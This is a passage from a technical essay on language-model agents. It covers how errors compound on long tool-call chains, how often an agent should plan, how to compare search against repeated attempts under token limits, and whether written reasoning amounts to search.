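The number of calls quadrupled and the input grew by 9%, while completions fell from 19 to 4. Compounding errors account for nearly all of the fall. Part of the fall comes from lower accuracy on later calls, since an accuracy of 98.8% throughout would have produced about 16 completions at the longest length. The environment was designed to let the model recover from mistakes by rejecting a wrong call and allowing another try. But the model always gave its most probable answer, so it may often have repeated the rejected call.

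In the reverse test, the researchers kept the number of required calls at eight and added irrelevant tables. As the average input grew from 542 to 2,390 tokens, completions fell from 8 of 20 to 7, though they dropped to 4 at some intermediate sizes. In this setting, adding text reduced completions less than adding steps did.

Neither test controls for every other factor. The names of old tables still accumulated in the input, and showing the most recent tables gives a hint about which one to use next. What the agent sees can also greatly affect its success at a fixed length. An untuned model with eight billion parameters completed none of 20 sixteen-call chains when it saw every table, and 16 of 20 when it saw only the contents needed for the next call.

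The chains never require more than one step of lookahead, because only one unfinished operation can run at a time. An agent with a perfect simulator could test both calls and discard the one the environment would reject. If the agent made no other errors, this one-step search would raise the small model's completions from 19 to 20 out of 20 on four-call chains, and from 4 to 20 on sixteen-call chains. The gain would be much larger on the longer chains, even though the search depth is the same. Training on sixteen-call chains would remove most of that gain, since another copy of the small model trained that way completed 17 of 20 with every table visible. Larger models trained at that length completed all 20.

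Higher accuracy on individual decisions doesn't always lead to more completed tasks. The study also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. After training on short tasks alone, the model agreed with 70% of the reference actions and completed 46 of 90 tasks. Training on tasks of mixed length instead raised agreement to 82% but reduced completions to 27. Many of these tasks can be solved in more than one way, and an agent that departs from the reference solution may have to continue from situations that the training examples did not cover.

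### How often an agent should plan

Many language-model agents follow the ReAct pattern of writing out reasoning before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is necessary. On long tasks, planning before every action used a lot of computation and lowered performance, but never planning also limited performance.

They then trained agents to decide when to plan, first on synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. These agents needed less experience and reached more complex goals. The agents did even better when they followed plans written by people, so the quality of their own plans partly limited their performance.

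A written plan stays in the model's context and can guide many actions, which is one reason to plan only occasionally. On one set of tasks with simulated bodies, Goh's team similarly found that searching at every tenth step worked as well as searching constantly. Replanning too often can also make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. But an experiment that varies planning frequency only on long tasks doesn't show that planning becomes more valuable as tasks lengthen. To show that, researchers would have to test each frequency at several task lengths while keeping the individual decisions equally hard.

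The effect of planning frequency on performance can also depend on the token limit. Suppose an action uses 100 tokens, a plan uses 900, and each run is limited to 60,000. An agent that plans before every action can take 60 actions, one that plans before every tenth can take about 315, and one that never plans can take 600. All three can finish a 50-action task, but the agent that plans before every action runs out of tokens on a 200-action task, even if every plan improves its next decision. This disadvantage would disappear if the token limit grew with the task.

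Explicit search, in which the agent simulates several possible actions and scores the results, needs a similar test. Suppose one ordinary attempt succeeds 20% of the time and an attempt with search uses five times as many tokens. If the agent can recognise a correct result, it could use those tokens for five independent attempts and succeed 67% of the time, so search should be compared with 67% rather than 20%. Repeated attempts can't replace search when the agent can't check its result or can't undo its actions, such as sending an email.

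An agent can also use extra computation to take more actions. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen et al., 2025) compared this approach with longer reasoning before each action, using agents that carry out tasks on websites. Prompting an agent to continue interacting improved its success rate without any training. Shen and colleagues then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, adjusting the maximum length of its runs during training. The resulting agents could explore, backtrack and change their plans within a single attempt.

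An agent can't learn what is on an unopened page by thinking more. Exploring works well on websites because most clicks are reversible. An agent has more reason to think ahead before an irreversible purchase, regardless of how many actions the whole task takes.

### Whether written reasoning counts as search

A language model can use written reasoning to simulate possible futures before it acts, as decision-time search does. At the junction of the maze, it might write that the left passage ends in a wall and the right one leads through a corridor to the exit, so it should go right. It has compared two futures, using its own knowledge as the simulator and the text as a record of the search.

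The same model might instead write that exits are usually on the right, which is a rule of thumb, or that it has already tried the left passage, which is a memory. Either sentence could improve the decision without any simulation. A passage that looks like a simulation could also be a justification for a choice the network had already made. Extra tokens also give the network more computation whatever their content, just as idle steps helped the Sokoban network when nothing on the screen changed.

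Another objection is that a language-model agent has no planner, because the model produces each token directly from its policy. Whether this rules out search depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, as in the mathematics experiments of He and colleagues, the model acts without searching. If the action is the tool call or mouse click that follows the reasoning, the reasoning tokens are computation before the action and may include a search. The second definition suits the question about long tasks better, because the outside world changes only when the agent makes the call or click. Under that definition, a reasoning model is a case of internal search, except that part of the search takes place in text.

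Bush and colleagues required evidence that the Sokoban network formed plans, evaluated their consequences and acted on them. Researchers could require the same evidence for a language-model agent, since reading its written reasoning is not enough to establish that it plans. They could edit one predicted consequence in that reasoning, for instance by writing that the corridor is blocked, and see whether the agent chooses differently. They could also replace the reasoning with filler of equal length to measure how much its content matters.

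Switching off all written reasoning is a poor way to measure the gain from search, because it also removes the agent's notes about what it has done. Suppose an agent completes 60% of long tasks with full reasoning, 50% when it may write only notes about the past, and 20% when it may write nothing. Looking ahead then adds at most 10 percentage points, and the other 30 come from the notes or the extra computation. Longer tasks leave more to remember, so the benefit of written reasoning could grow with task length even if the agent never looked further ahead.
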